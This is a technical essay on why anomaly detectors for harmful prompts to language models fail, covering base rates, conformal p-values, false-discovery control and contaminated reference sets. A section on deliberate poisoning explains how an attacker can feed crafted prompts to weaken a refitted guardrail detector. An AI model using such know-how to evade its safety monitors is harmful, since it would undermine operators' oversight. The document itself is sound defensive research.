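The first row has 109 false alarms for every true one. The second row uses a stricter threshold, which must also catch fewer harmful prompts. Its 20% catch rate is only an illustration, but precision would be just 31% even if the detector still caught 45.7%. At a 45.7% catch rate, the detector could flag no more than one in about 2,200 harmless prompts for half of its flags to be right, and no more than one in about 19,700 for nine in ten to be right.

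Benchmarks hide this problem because a much larger share of their prompts are harmful. About 90% of LatentBiopsy's flags were correct on a test set where half the prompts were harmful. If only 0.1% of prompts were harmful and its error rates stayed the same, between 0.7% and 1.3% of its flags would be correct.

The last row of the table shows that with fixed error rates, precision rises with prevalence. Anomaly detectors still have trouble when harm is common, because harmful prompts get into the reference set and start to look normal, which changes the error rates. Even at fixed rates, the harmful share of the prompts that the detector passes grows with prevalence, from about 0.06% at 0.1% prevalence to 12.5%, or 108,600 harmful prompts a day, at 20%.

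Some detectors don't have fixed error rates. T3's error rates depend on the rest of the batch, so its precision on rare harm could be lower than the formula gives.

### A lesson from network security

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a medical test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, only about 1% of those who test positive are sick. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks.

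Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 records in every 100,000 came from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real, so the catch rate matters much less than the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would pay attention to them. He inferred from studies of operators in power stations and paper mills that people lose faith in an alarm once about half of its warnings are false.

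He then compared this requirement with published results. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, though he could find only one study that measured them properly. Some detectors based on known attacks came close to meeting the requirement. He also suspected that one large evaluation had made detectors look better than they were, because it introduced new attacks in the test but no new kinds of ordinary traffic. Most tests of prompt detectors have the same weakness.

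Ten years later, Sommer and Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why anomaly detection was rarely used in practice despite its popularity in network-security research. They gave several reasons besides base rates. Machine learning is better at recognising things it has seen before than at finding new ones. Errors do far more damage in security than in a shop's book recommendations. Network traffic varies enormously even when nothing is wrong. An alarm shows that something is unusual, but an analyst still has to work out whether it matters under the site's policy. Good test data are also scarce, and attackers try to evade the detector.

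Most of this applies to prompts. The variety of ordinary traffic is probably an even greater problem for a general chatbot than for an office network, as the results on benign shift suggest. An unusual prompt, like unusual network traffic, does not necessarily violate policy, but it is easier to check because a reviewer or a language model can read it, while a strange pattern of network packets may take hours to explain. Test data are also a little less scarce, since researchers have published large collections of real conversations. How much an error matters depends on what the operator does with a flagged prompt.

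One of Axelsson's assumptions applies less well to public chatbots. He thought that a site where intrusions made up 30% or more of activity would have much more serious problems than the performance of its detector. For a public chatbot, a high share of prohibited requests is undesirable but possible.

### How common are harmful prompts?

Published figures range from about 0.05% to 30%, mainly because they count different things.

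The highest reported rates of harmful prompts come from public chat logs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a website where visitors could try and compare chatbots. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected *WildChat* by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their conversations. Both services probably attracted more people who wanted to test a model's limits than an ordinary product does. The study of clustering-based defences shows how much the measured rate depends on the judge that decides which prompts are harmful.

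Companies report much lower figures for narrower categories. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated how often people mention suicidal thoughts or plans. Such messages are rarely prohibited requests, but the estimate is useful because it covers both users and messages. Cunningham and colleagues report the share of production traffic that their classifiers flagged.

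| Source | What it counts | Who decides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Conversations with toxic content | OpenAI's moderation classifier | about 5% |
| WildChat | Toxic user messages | Either of two classifiers | about 10% |
| Clustering study | Opening prompts removed as toxic or unsafe | Labels from the sources, then a panel of AI models | about 6% |
| Clustering study | The same prompts | Labels from the sources, then one strict AI judge | about 30% |
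| OpenAI | Users in a week with signs of suicidal planning | OpenAI | about 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts | OpenAI | about 0.05% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Traffic flagged for forbidden content | The classifiers themselves | 0.05% |

None of these figures is the prevalence of harmful prompts as an operator would define it. Toxicity classifiers count sexual role-play that some products allow, and they can miss a politely worded request for help with a weapon. The definition matters because the detector in the example, with its original error rates, would have a precision of about 0.5% at a prevalence of 0.05% and about 50% at a prevalence of 10%. An operator who worries about all toxic content may therefore find an anomaly detector's flags worth reading, but one who worries about a rare and dangerous category won't.

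Most of these figures also come from automated classifiers, which have a base-rate problem of their own. The share of traffic that a classifier flags is

q = πt + (1 − π)f.

In the first row of the million-prompt example, the detector flags 50,407 prompts, or 5.04%, which is about fifty times the true prevalence of 0.1%. The prevalence can be recovered with π = (q − f)/(t − f), where q is the share of prompts flagged, f is the false-positive rate and t is the true-positive rate, but the result is very sensitive to f when harm is rare. If the operator believed that the false-positive rate was 4.9% instead of 5%, the estimate would more than triple, from 0.1% to 0.34%. The 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues may also include false flags, so it is only an upper limit on the harmful traffic that their system caught.

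Having people label a random sample is a more reliable way to estimate prevalence, but it takes a lot of work. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 prompts would contain ten harmful ones on average. By chance alone, it could easily contain anywhere from 4 to 17, so estimates from different samples could differ by a factor of about four.

The chance of falsely flagging a user at least once can be much higher than the false-positive rate per prompt. Suppose someone sends 100 harmless prompts and the detector makes independent errors on 5% of them. It has a 99.4% chance of flagging this person at least once. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the chance is still 9.5%. Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, since a person who writes in a rare language will trigger the detector repeatedly while others never do. Even so, an operator who suspends accounts after a single flag needs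 a much lower false-positive rate than one who only delays a response.

### Turning scores into p-values

An operator who doesn't know the prevalence can't work out precision from Bayes' rule. Conformal inference, a family of methods that compares the ranks of new and held-out data, can limit the share of false alarms without that knowledge. The version in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) works with any anomaly detector and takes three steps:

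1. Split the benign reference set in two. Fit the detector to one part and use it to score the n prompts in the other, called the calibration set.
2. Score the new prompt and count the calibration prompts that score at least as high.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is the p-value:

 p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (n + 1).

If 11 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as a new prompt, the new prompt's p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012. A benign prompt from the same distribution as the calibration prompts has at most a 1.2% chance of a p-value this small, regardless of the data's shape or the detector's quality. A threshold set on held-out prompts gives the same kind of guarantee.

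A p-value of 0.012 doesn't mean that the prompt has a 1.2% chance of being benign, because that chance also depends on how common harmful prompts are. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, it may be well above 90%. Flagging every prompt with a p-value of 0.05 or less sets the false-positive rate at 5%, so it would produce the same 50,000 false alarms.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

The false-discovery rate is the expected share of flagged prompts that are benign, where a batch with no flags counts as zero. A rate of 10% means that precision averages 90% or better, with batches that have no flags counted as perfect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995, aims for a chosen rate α in a batch of m prompts:

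1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with αk/m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than αk/m, and flag the k prompts with the smallest p-values.

Suppose α is 10% and a batch has ten prompts, with p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.045 and six above 0.2. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value is the last one below its limit, so the procedure flags the first three prompts.

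If the same three prompts are in a batch of 1,000 in which all the other p-values are above 0.05, the limits shrink to 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003, and the procedure flags nothing. This is sensible because about 12 of 1,000 benign prompts would fall below a cutoff of 0.012 by chance, so three small p-values are no evidence of harm. In general, in a batch of m prompts, at most about mc benign prompts fall below a cutoff c. If k prompts fall below it in total, the estimated share of false alarms is mc/k, and the procedure picks the loosest cutoff at which this estimate is no more than α. At a given cutoff, a larger number of small p-values therefore lowers the estimated share of false alarms, as higher prevalence does in Bayes' rule.

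*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the p-values are dependent because they all come from one calibration set. If the calibration prompts happen to have unusually low scores, every new prompt gets a smaller p-value. The 2021 study proved that the procedure still controls the false-discovery rate under this kind of dependence.

However, the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, like the false-positive rate of a held-out threshold, and an operator has only one set. In a simulation with 1,000 test points, 10% of them outliers, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* found that ordinary p-values kept the false discovery rate under control for a given calibration set only if the set was very large. Adjusted p-values kept it under control for at least 90% of calibration sets, as intended.

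The false-discovery rate is also an average over batches. On a day without harmful prompts, every flag is false, so the share of false alarms is 100% if anything is flagged and zero otherwise. The guarantee then only means that the operator sees flags on at most one such day in ten. This is useful for someone with a small product and very rare misuse, but most people would understand "90% precision" differently.

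### How many reference prompts does rare harm require?

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is its value when the new prompt scores higher than every calibration prompt. To flag k prompts out of m, the procedure needs p-values of αk/m or less, so the calibration set must satisfy

n + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

If an operator wants to flag the 457 harmful prompts in a batch of one million with α at 10%, the limit is 0.1 × 457/1,000,000, or 0.0000457, which requires at least 21,881 calibration prompts. This requirement depends mainly on the share of traffic that the detector can correctly flag. The batch size mostly cancels out, because a batch twice as large contains twice as many harmful prompts.

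| Prevalence | Flagged, if the detector catches 45.7% | Largest p-value allowed | Calibration prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91,400 | 0.00914 | about 110 |
| 1% | 4,570 | 0.000457 | about 2,200 |
| 0.1% | 457 | 0.0000457 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 46 | 0.0000046 | about 219,000 |

To flag a single harmful prompt in a million, the operator would need about ten million.

These figures are minimums because they assume that each flagged prompt scores higher than every calibration prompt. If ten calibration prompts score as high, the operator needs eleven times as many calibration prompts, or about 240,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The calibration prompts must also be benign, since unnoticed harmful ones would tend to have high scores and raise every p-value.

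With a smaller set of 2,000 calibration prompts, the procedure will almost always flag nothing, even if the detector scores every harmful prompt above every benign one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, so the procedure can't flag anything in a million prompts unless at least 4,998 of them reach its cutoff. Only 1,000 prompts are harmful, and on average about 500 benign ones will also outscore the whole calibration set. The total of about 1,500 is far too few.

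More calibration data removes this obstacle but doesn't improve the detector, which must still score many harmful prompts higher than all but about one in 20,000 benign prompts. Nobody has shown that FreqMask-KM or T3 can do this on live traffic, and results at a 5% false-positive rate are very weak evidence of how they would perform at about 0.005%.

### A test on malicious prompts

Splitting the reference set leaves less data for fitting and calibration, and the result depends on the particular split. An operator could repeat the split until the flags looked right. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full-conformal novelty detection*, avoid the split by fitting the detector to the reference set and the new batch together, without labels showing which set each prompt came from. The new prompts can affect the detector, but it treats a benign new prompt just like a reference prompt, so their ranks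 can still be compared fairly.

In the more flexible versions of this method, a different detector can score each new prompt. The p-values may then depend on one another in ways that break the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, and Lee and colleagues construct a small example in which a target of 50% leads to an actual rate of 60%. They therefore use e-values, which measure evidence on another scale. An e-value is never negative, and for a benign prompt it averages at most 1, so a large value is surprising. Their e-value for a new prompt with score V is

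e = (n + 1) / (1 + number of reference scores ≥ T) if V ≥ T, and 0 otherwise,

where T is a threshold that the method computes from all the scores. The procedure flags the k prompts with the largest e-values, for the largest k at which each of those values is at least m/(αk). This controls the false-discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. It tends to miss more outliers, so the researchers add a step that raises some e-values without losing the guarantee.

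They tested the method on prompts, using 2,000 benign reference examples and batches of 100, of which 20 were malicious. The embeddings came from three models in a study of prompt injection by Ayub and Majumdar (2024), so the test is closer to detecting adversarial prompts than harmful ones in general. They reduced each embedding to 40 numbers and scored it with isolation forests of 50, 100, 200 and 400 trees, which gave twelve detectors across the three models. For each new prompt, the method combined the three detectors that seemed to work best, without using labels.

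Over 1,000 repetitions, the average share of false alarms stayed below every target tested. Power, the average share of malicious prompts flagged, was close to that of the best of the twelve detectors, chosen with hindsight, and well above that of the worst. It was also about as high as with the best hindsight choices for methods that split the reference set. The paper plots power without giving values, so its main evidence for prompts is the ranking of the methods.

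The set-up also differs greatly from conditions where harm is rare. With 2,000 reference prompts, a batch of 100 and a target of 10%, the procedure flags any prompt that outscores the whole reference set. If it flags 20 prompts, as many as 39 reference prompts can score as high as the lowest-scoring flagged prompt. At a prevalence of 0.1%, nine out of ten such batches would contain no harmful prompts.

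The first version of the paper used credit-card fraud instead, which shows the effect of a small reference set more clearly. The full data contain 492 frauds among about 285,000 transactions, or 0.17%, but the test batches of 100 contained five or ten frauds. The reference set had 50 legitimate transactions, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/51. At the strictest target, 20%, the procedure had to flag at least ten transactions or none, and some batches contained only five frauds. The prompt experiment avoids this problem because its reference set is much larger, but an operator with a million prompts a day would face it again.

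### What happens when benign traffic changes

All of these guarantees assume that benign prompts in the new batch come from the same distribution as the reference set. Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail when an operator collects the benign reference prompts from a selected group of people. Those prompts may differ from the general public's, in which case the method no longer controls the false-discovery rate.

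When harm is rare, even a small shift in benign traffic can lower precision sharply. Suppose the detector catches 457 harmful prompts and flags only 0.005% of familiar benign ones, giving about 50 false alarms and 90% precision. If a new feature then accounts for 1% of benign traffic, about 10,000 prompts, and a tenth of these score above the threshold, they add about 1,000 false alarms and precision falls to 30%. A tenth is not an extreme assumption, since the uncalibrated FreqMask-KM flagged more than that on every model, although at a much looser threshold.

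The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would then make things worse. It counts the new prompts as extra discoveries, and because its cutoff, αk/m, is proportional to the number of flags k, tripling the flags makes the cutoff three times as loose. The new prompts don't come from the reference distribution, so flagging them is correct in a narrow sense, but the procedure controls false claims of novelty rather than the false claims of harm that the operator wanted to control.

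If the operator knows how the benign traffic has changed, there is a remedy. Each prompt z gets a weight w(z), which is its probability density among current benign prompts divided by its density in the reference set. The p-value of a new prompt becomes

p = [w(new) + sum of w over reference prompts that score at least as high] / [w(new) + sum of w over all reference prompts].

Suppose 10% of the reference prompts are in Hindi, but the share in live benign traffic has grown to 20%. If nothing else has changed, each Hindi prompt gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2, and every other prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. High-scoring Hindi prompts in the reference set then count for more, so a new Hindi prompt has to be more unusual to get a small p-value. Lee and colleagues prove that a weighted version of their e-values restores the guarantee.

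The proof assumes the true weights are known, but an operator would usually have to estimate them from traffic that may contain harmful prompts. Weighting also can't help with kinds of prompts missing from the reference set. If that set contains no Hindi, the density in the weight's denominator is zero for Hindi prompts, and the operator has to collect some benign ones before the p-values are valid for those users.

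## Why the method fails when harmful prompts are common

When harmful prompts are more common, a larger share of the prompts a detector flags are harmful, but only if its error rates stay the same. They rarely do when the detector was trained on the same traffic it screens.

An unfiltered reference set follows the same mixture of the benign distribution b and the harmful distribution h as live traffic,

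(1 − ε) b + ε h,

where ε is the contamination. The detector fits its description of normal to the whole mixture. When ε is 0.1%, the mixture is almost the same as b, which is why rarity usually helps a detector learn. When ε is 20%, the detector learns, quite correctly, that one normal kind of prompt is a harmful one.

### One number per prompt

Suppose a representation gives each prompt a single number. Benign prompts follow a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts follow one centred at 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the two groups barely overlap. The detector estimates one mean and one standard deviation from the reference set. It scores each prompt by how many standard deviations it is from that mean, which is the Mahalanobis distance in one dimension.

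The pooled mean is 4ε, and the pooled variance is

(1 − ε) · 1² + ε · 0.5² + ε(1 − ε) · 4².

The last term comes from the gap between the groups. At ε = 20%, the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8 + 0.05 + 2.56 = 3.41, so the standard deviation is 1.85. The harmful centre is then (4 − 0.8)/1.85 = 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 4 for a clean reference set.

| Harmful share of reference set | Distance of harmful centre | Distance of benign centre | Harmful prompts more than 3 deviations away | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
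|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 98% | 99.8% | 1.000 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.04 | 93% | 99.7% | 1.000 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.15 | 39% | 99% | 0.999 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.26 | 2% | 95% | 0.998 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 0.43 | 0% | 56% | 0.984 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0% | 0.1% | 0.763 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 0.500 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0% | 0% | 0.237 |

When 10% of prompts are harmful, a rule that flags anything more than 3 standard deviations from the mean barely works. The ranking is still almost perfect, so an operator who set the threshold on verified benign prompts could catch 95% of the harmful ones. At 20%, even that threshold misses almost half of them, although the AUROC is still 0.984. At 50%, the harmful and benign centres are equally far from the mean, and above 50% the detector ranks harmful prompts as more normal than benign ones.

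An unsupervised detector does not know whether harmful prompts will have higher or lower values than normal ones. In tests of LatentBiopsy, harmful prompts had higher values in one model and lower values in another. If an operator knew that harmful prompts always had higher values, they could rank prompts by the value itself, and contamination would not affect the ranking.

### Masking and swamping

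The table combines two effects that statisticians call masking and swamping. In masking, anomalies hide one another by shifting the detector's estimates. In the example, harmful prompts pull the mean towards themselves and increase the standard deviation, and at ε = 20% the gap between the two groups accounts for three quarters of the variance. A harmful prompt at a distance of 4 would stand out clearly if it were the only one among a thousand prompts, but it looks unremarkable when two hundred of them are harmful.

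Swamping means that benign prompts start to look odd. At ε = 40%, a benign prompt at −1, which is ordinary for its group, lies 1.2 pooled standard deviations from the mean, while the harmful centre lies only 1.1 away. A reviewer working through the highest scores would find more and more harmless prompts there as harmful prompts became more common.

Both effects are worst for detectors that summarise the whole reference set with one centre and one spread, but masking also affects other detectors. A Gaussian mixture with a spare component can fit that component to the harmful prompts, which gives a typical harmful prompt a high density and therefore a low anomaly score. An autoencoder trained on enough harmful prompts learns to reconstruct them, so they also get low anomaly scores.

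### Twenty copies are enough

Nearest-neighbour detectors are affected less by the share of harmful prompts than by how many of them resemble one another, because these detectors don't estimate a mean. If a detector averages the distance to the 20 nearest reference prompts, 20 near-copies of an attack in the reference set will make the next copy look normal. In a set of a million prompts, those copies make up only 0.002%.

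In *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) tested detectors on 47 collections of tabular data, such as medical measurements and card payments, once with a clean reference set and once with anomalies left in at their natural rate. In http, a collection of web-connection records, only 0.39% of records are anomalies. A nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.999 on http with the clean reference set but 0.016 with the contaminated one, which means it almost always ranked anomalies as more normal than normal records.

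The local outlier factor's AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.268, probably because of the size of the anomaly cluster. The researchers cut the collection to 10,000 records and put 70% of them in the reference set, which left about 27 anomalies there, more than the 20 neighbours the detector averaged over. ZEN, their own nearest-neighbour method, averages over 50 and kept an AUROC of 0.994, though it also differs in other ways.

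The isolation forest's performance did not drop at all on http. Each of its trees normally uses a random sample of 256 records, which would contain one http anomaly on average, so there are few other anomalies to make each one look normal. At a contamination of 20%, each sample would contain about 51 anomalies, and sampling would do much less to prevent this effect.

Dense clusters can also cause swamping in the local outlier factor, which compares a prompt's density with that of its neighbours. Suppose the reference set contains hundreds of copies of a jailbreak template. If a harmless prompt resembles the template, but less closely than the copies resemble one another, its neighbours have a much higher density than it does, so it looks isolated.

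An operator can remove near-copies from the reference set before fitting. But many harmless prompts are near-copies too, since products wrap user requests in fixed instructions and people send the same short questions. If the operator keeps only one copy of each, these common prompts will look rare.

### Flagging a fixed share

Some detectors flag a fixed share of prompts regardless of how many are harmful. PyOD, a widely used software library, takes the expected share of anomalies (the "contamination") as a parameter and sets its default threshold so that this share of the reference set scores above it. If this share is q, the fraction of prompts that are harmful is ε, and live traffic has the same mix of prompts as the reference set, the detector can catch at most q/ε of the harmful prompts. When 20% of prompts are harmful, a detector set to flag 1% of prompts can catch at most 5% of the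 harmful ones, even if it scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one.

Reviewers can easily overlook this failure because most of the flagged prompts they see are harmful. In the worked example at ε = 20%, the method flags the 1% of prompts farthest from the mean, and about 95% of those are harmful. It still misses more than 95% of all harmful prompts.

In a one-class support vector machine, the setting ν imposes a similar quota by limiting the share of reference prompts outside the boundary. With ν at 1% and contamination at 20%, at least 95% of the harmful reference prompts must lie inside. A threshold set on held-out traffic has the same problem unless the harmful prompts have been removed. Setting the threshold on verified benign prompts solves this, because the operator can then fix the false-positive rate and let the number of flags grow with the number of harmful prompts,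 but it doesn't repair a ranking that contamination has already damaged.

### What robust estimates can repair

Statisticians have long had estimators that a minority of bad data can't move far. The simplest approach replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to match the standard deviation of a bell curve. In the worked example with 10% contamination, the 3-deviation rule then catches 80% of harmful prompts instead of 2%. With 20% contamination, it catches 17% instead of almost none.

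For data with many dimensions, the minimum covariance determinant method estimates the centre and spread from only the half of the reference set that fits in the smallest ellipsoid. The detector then uses these estimates to compute the Mahalanobis distance as usual. Harmful prompts don't affect the estimates if they are few and lie outside that half.

These methods need a benign majority, and a better estimator cannot remove that requirement without further information. If 60% of the prompts in an unlabelled dataset are harmful, swapping the names of the two groups leaves the data unchanged but makes 40% harmful. A robust estimator fits the larger group in both cases, and only outside knowledge can establish that this group is benign.

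If harmful prompts are tightly packed, the method can fail even before they make up half the data. In the worked example, the most compact half shifts from the benign group to the harmful one at about 45% contamination, because the harmful prompts lie closer together. On a general chatbot, benign prompts also form many groups instead of one. An estimator that keeps only the most compact half may discard prompts containing code or Hindi along with the attacks, and the detector will then flag the people who write them.

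### Deliberate poisoning

An attacker can also contaminate the data deliberately. Someone who knows that an operator refits its detector on recent traffic, or on a public collection, can contribute prompts designed to change what the detector classifies as normal. Security researchers call this poisoning. The poisoner aims to weaken a later version of the detector, rather than to get a disguised prompt past the current one.

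Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) studied data poisoning in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, using a one-class support vector machine that monitors the requests programs make to an operating system. They added malicious records to its supposedly normal training data, equal to 5% to 20% of the normal records. The most damaging strategy was to add records far outside the model's current boundary. With less than 10% poison, this could reduce accuracy to 0.5, which is chance on their balanced test. The attacker knew the model's parameters and how it represented the data, which few outsiders would know about a commercial guardrail.

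Zhang and colleagues then cleaned the data with a clustering program that groups points with enough close neighbours and discards the rest. Accuracy returned to about its original level or slightly above. However, their procedure is designed for normal data that forms a single cluster. If it finds more than one, it raises an alarm that an expert has to investigate, and this would happen every time with a chatbot's varied traffic.

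The records that did the most damage were far from normal data, so a cleaning program could find them relatively easily. A dense cluster of poisoned records close to benign prompts would be harder to remove. Operators can reduce the risk by limiting how much any one account contributes to the reference set. They can also hold out some known harmful prompts and check that a refitted detector still gives them high scores.

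### Experiments with controlled contamination

The best controlled experiments use sensor readings and tables of measurements, not prompts. They can show how different types of detector respond to contamination, but not how much contamination a language-model operator could tolerate.

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) used nearly 450,000 readings from a water-treatment test plant, 12% of them recorded during attacks. They fitted 11 detectors to normal readings, then added attack readings to the reference set in amounts from 1% to 10% of the normal ones. They either chose the attack readings at random or took those most similar to the average normal reading. In a third condition, they added noise to normal readings, which had little effect.

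The table gives F1 scores for ten of the detectors. The last column is the largest loss under any condition.

| Detector | F1 with clean reference set | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angles to nearby points | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 0.648 |
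| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram of each measurement | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.126 |

The detectors that did best on clean data lost the most. With 1% random attack readings, the local outlier factor's F1 fell from 0.876 to about 0.40 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.848 to about 0.34. At their worst, both did about as well as flagging every reading, which would give an F1 of 0.22. Contamination must have damaged the anomaly scores themselves. Ozbek and colleagues had used clean labelled data to choose a new threshold for each contaminated detector, so a badly placed threshold can't explain losses this large.

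The test conditions probably exaggerate how much contamination would harm nearest-neighbour methods on varied attacks. The researchers split the readings at random, so the contaminated reference set would often have held a near-duplicate of an attack reading in the test set, from moments earlier or later in the same attack. For prompts, the closest parallel is an attacker who sends many versions of one template.

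The minimum covariance determinant lost more than ordinary principal component analysis did, even though it is designed to resist contamination. The one-class support vector machine lost little, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reduced one to chance. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues used different data and an attacker who chose the most damaging records. Resistance to random contamination therefore doesn't guarantee protection against poisoning.

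Across Bershtman and Cohen's 47 collections, the average AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 0.851 with a clean reference set to 0.739 with a contaminated one. The local outlier factor fell from 0.829 to 0.654, while the isolation forest fell less, from 0.796 to 0.764. The nearest-neighbour detector was clearly better than the isolation forest with a clean reference set but slightly worse with a contaminated one. The test sets also differ between the two conditions, so the reference set alone does not explain these losses.

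ZEN is designed to limit the damage from anomalies among the reference records by giving a low weight to records that lie far from their neighbours. It then divides every distance to a record by that record's weight, so a new record next to a suspected anomaly no longer counts as having a close neighbour. Among the 5% of reference records with the lowest weights, 31% were anomalies, compared with 12% in the reference sets overall.

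In a separate experiment on eight collections, the researchers kept the test set fixed and added anomalies to the reference set until they made up 20% of it. The weights lowered ZEN's average AUROC by 0.005 with no contamination, and raised it by 0.001 at 2% contamination, 0.015 at 10% and 0.020 at 20%. These gains are small, and with only eight collections the gain at 20% is not statistically significant. The weights also can't help when the anomalies are not isolated. On one of the 47 collections, where the anomalies were close to other records, cleaning lowered the AUROC by 0.06.

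The collections come from *ADBench* (2022), a benchmark that compares detectors with no labels, some labels and full labels. It found no unsupervised detector reliably better than the rest and concluded that the choice of algorithm matters. That choice is hard to make without labels, because an operator choosing between nearest neighbours and an isolation forest would need to know how contaminated the reference set is and whether the harmful prompts in it form clusters.

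### When the reference set is clean

None of this damage occurs if the reference set contains only benign prompts. In the worked example, a detector fitted to clean data catches 98% of harmful prompts with the 3-deviation rule, whether they make up 1% or 60% of live traffic. An operator can therefore fit a one-class detector to verified benign prompts and use it where harmful prompts are very common.

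A reference set of benign prompts is hard to keep both clean and current. Benign traffic changes, so the operator has to add recent prompts, and in a deployment where 20% of prompts are harmful, the operator must check these additions carefully. An existing guardrail that removed 90% of the harmful prompts and no benign ones would lower contamination to 2.4%.

That is a large improvement, but the harmful prompts that remain are the ones the existing guardrail fails to recognise, and the operator wants the anomaly detector to find those. If the guardrail misses one kind of attack entirely, all attacks of that kind stay in the reference set and can make later ones look normal.

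### When more harm helps

An operator with a clean reference set can also use the unlabelled traffic by training a classifier to tell the two apart, as Blanchard and colleagues do. Researchers call this learning from positive and unlabelled examples, where "positive" means the labelled class, here the benign one. Blanchard and colleagues explicitly do not assume that harmful examples are rare.

This method easily finds clusters of near-copies, which a nearest-neighbour detector fitted to the pile misses. A single harmful prompt in a region full of benign ones looks benign, but thousands of them make the pile denser in that region than the clean set, and this difference reveals them.

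More harm also makes learning more accurate. For a suitable family of classifiers and a chosen false-positive rate, Blanchard and colleagues bound how many more harmful prompts the learned classifier misses than the best one in the family would. The bound is proportional to

(1/ε) · (sampling error of the clean set + sampling error of the pile).

The factor 1/ε arises because the operator can't observe the true-positive rate t directly and has to work it out from the false-positive rate f and the share q of the pile that the classifier flags:

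t = [q − (1 − ε)f] / ε.

An error of 0.1 percentage points in q becomes an error of 0.5 percentage points in t when ε is 20%, but 100 percentage points when ε is 0.1%, which makes the estimate worthless. Sampling error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so the operator would need about 40,000 times as much data at 0.1% to get the same guarantee as at 20%.

A benign shift in the prompts, which the classifier also picks out, does relatively less damage when harmful prompts are common. If 1% of production prompts come from a new product feature, they outnumber the harmful prompts ten to one when the prevalence of harm is 0.1%, but at 20% the harmful prompts outnumber them twenty to one.

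### VLMGuard at 90% harmful

VLMGuard, Fang and colleagues' method, is the most surprising exception because it works without a clean set. On prompts that combine text with images, its AUROC was 0.967 when 10% of the unlabelled training prompts were harmful, 0.949 at 50% and 0.958 at 90%. It did worse when harmful prompts were rare, with an AUROC of 0.920 at 0.5% and 0.882 at 0.1%, where the training data contained a single harmful prompt.

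VLMGuard subtracts the average activation from every prompt's activation and finds the few directions along which the results vary most, rather than looking for sparse regions. A prompt's score is the sum of its squared positions along these directions, with more weight on directions with more variation. VLMGuard then uses a threshold on this score to split the prompts into two provisional groups, and trains the final classifier, a small neural network, on them.

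A dense group of harmful prompts can help this approach. If harmful and harmless prompts have different average activations, a distance Δ apart, that difference adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the averages, where ε is the fraction of prompts that are harmful. The added variance is largest when half the prompts are harmful. When very few are, differences in topic or length can easily outweigh it. On two of the three test collections, the three strongest directions captured about 56% of the squared distance between the averages when 0.5% of prompts were harmful, and about 90% when 5% were.

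The provisional labels improved accordingly. When 0.5% of the prompts were harmful, VLMGuard put 20 in the harmful group, and 5 of those were harmful. When 10% were harmful, it selected 213, of which 135 were harmful, and missed 7. The final network corrects some of the remaining errors. Paraphrasing benign prompts by translating them into another language and back raised their raw scores, which then overlapped with those of harmful prompts, but the network still separated the two groups fairly well.

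However, the theory behind the scores doesn't explain why the method should work at 50% or above. Fang and colleagues prove that the average harmful score exceeds the average benign score by at least

(1 − 2ε) · α · Δ² − 2kσ²,

where k is the number of directions, α is the share of the squared separation that they capture and σ² limits the variance within each group. The first term is zero at 50% and negative beyond it, for the same reason that the two centres become equally distant in the worked example. The formula is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the method must fail. Harmful prompts might still score higher if they vary more than benign ones along the chosen directions.

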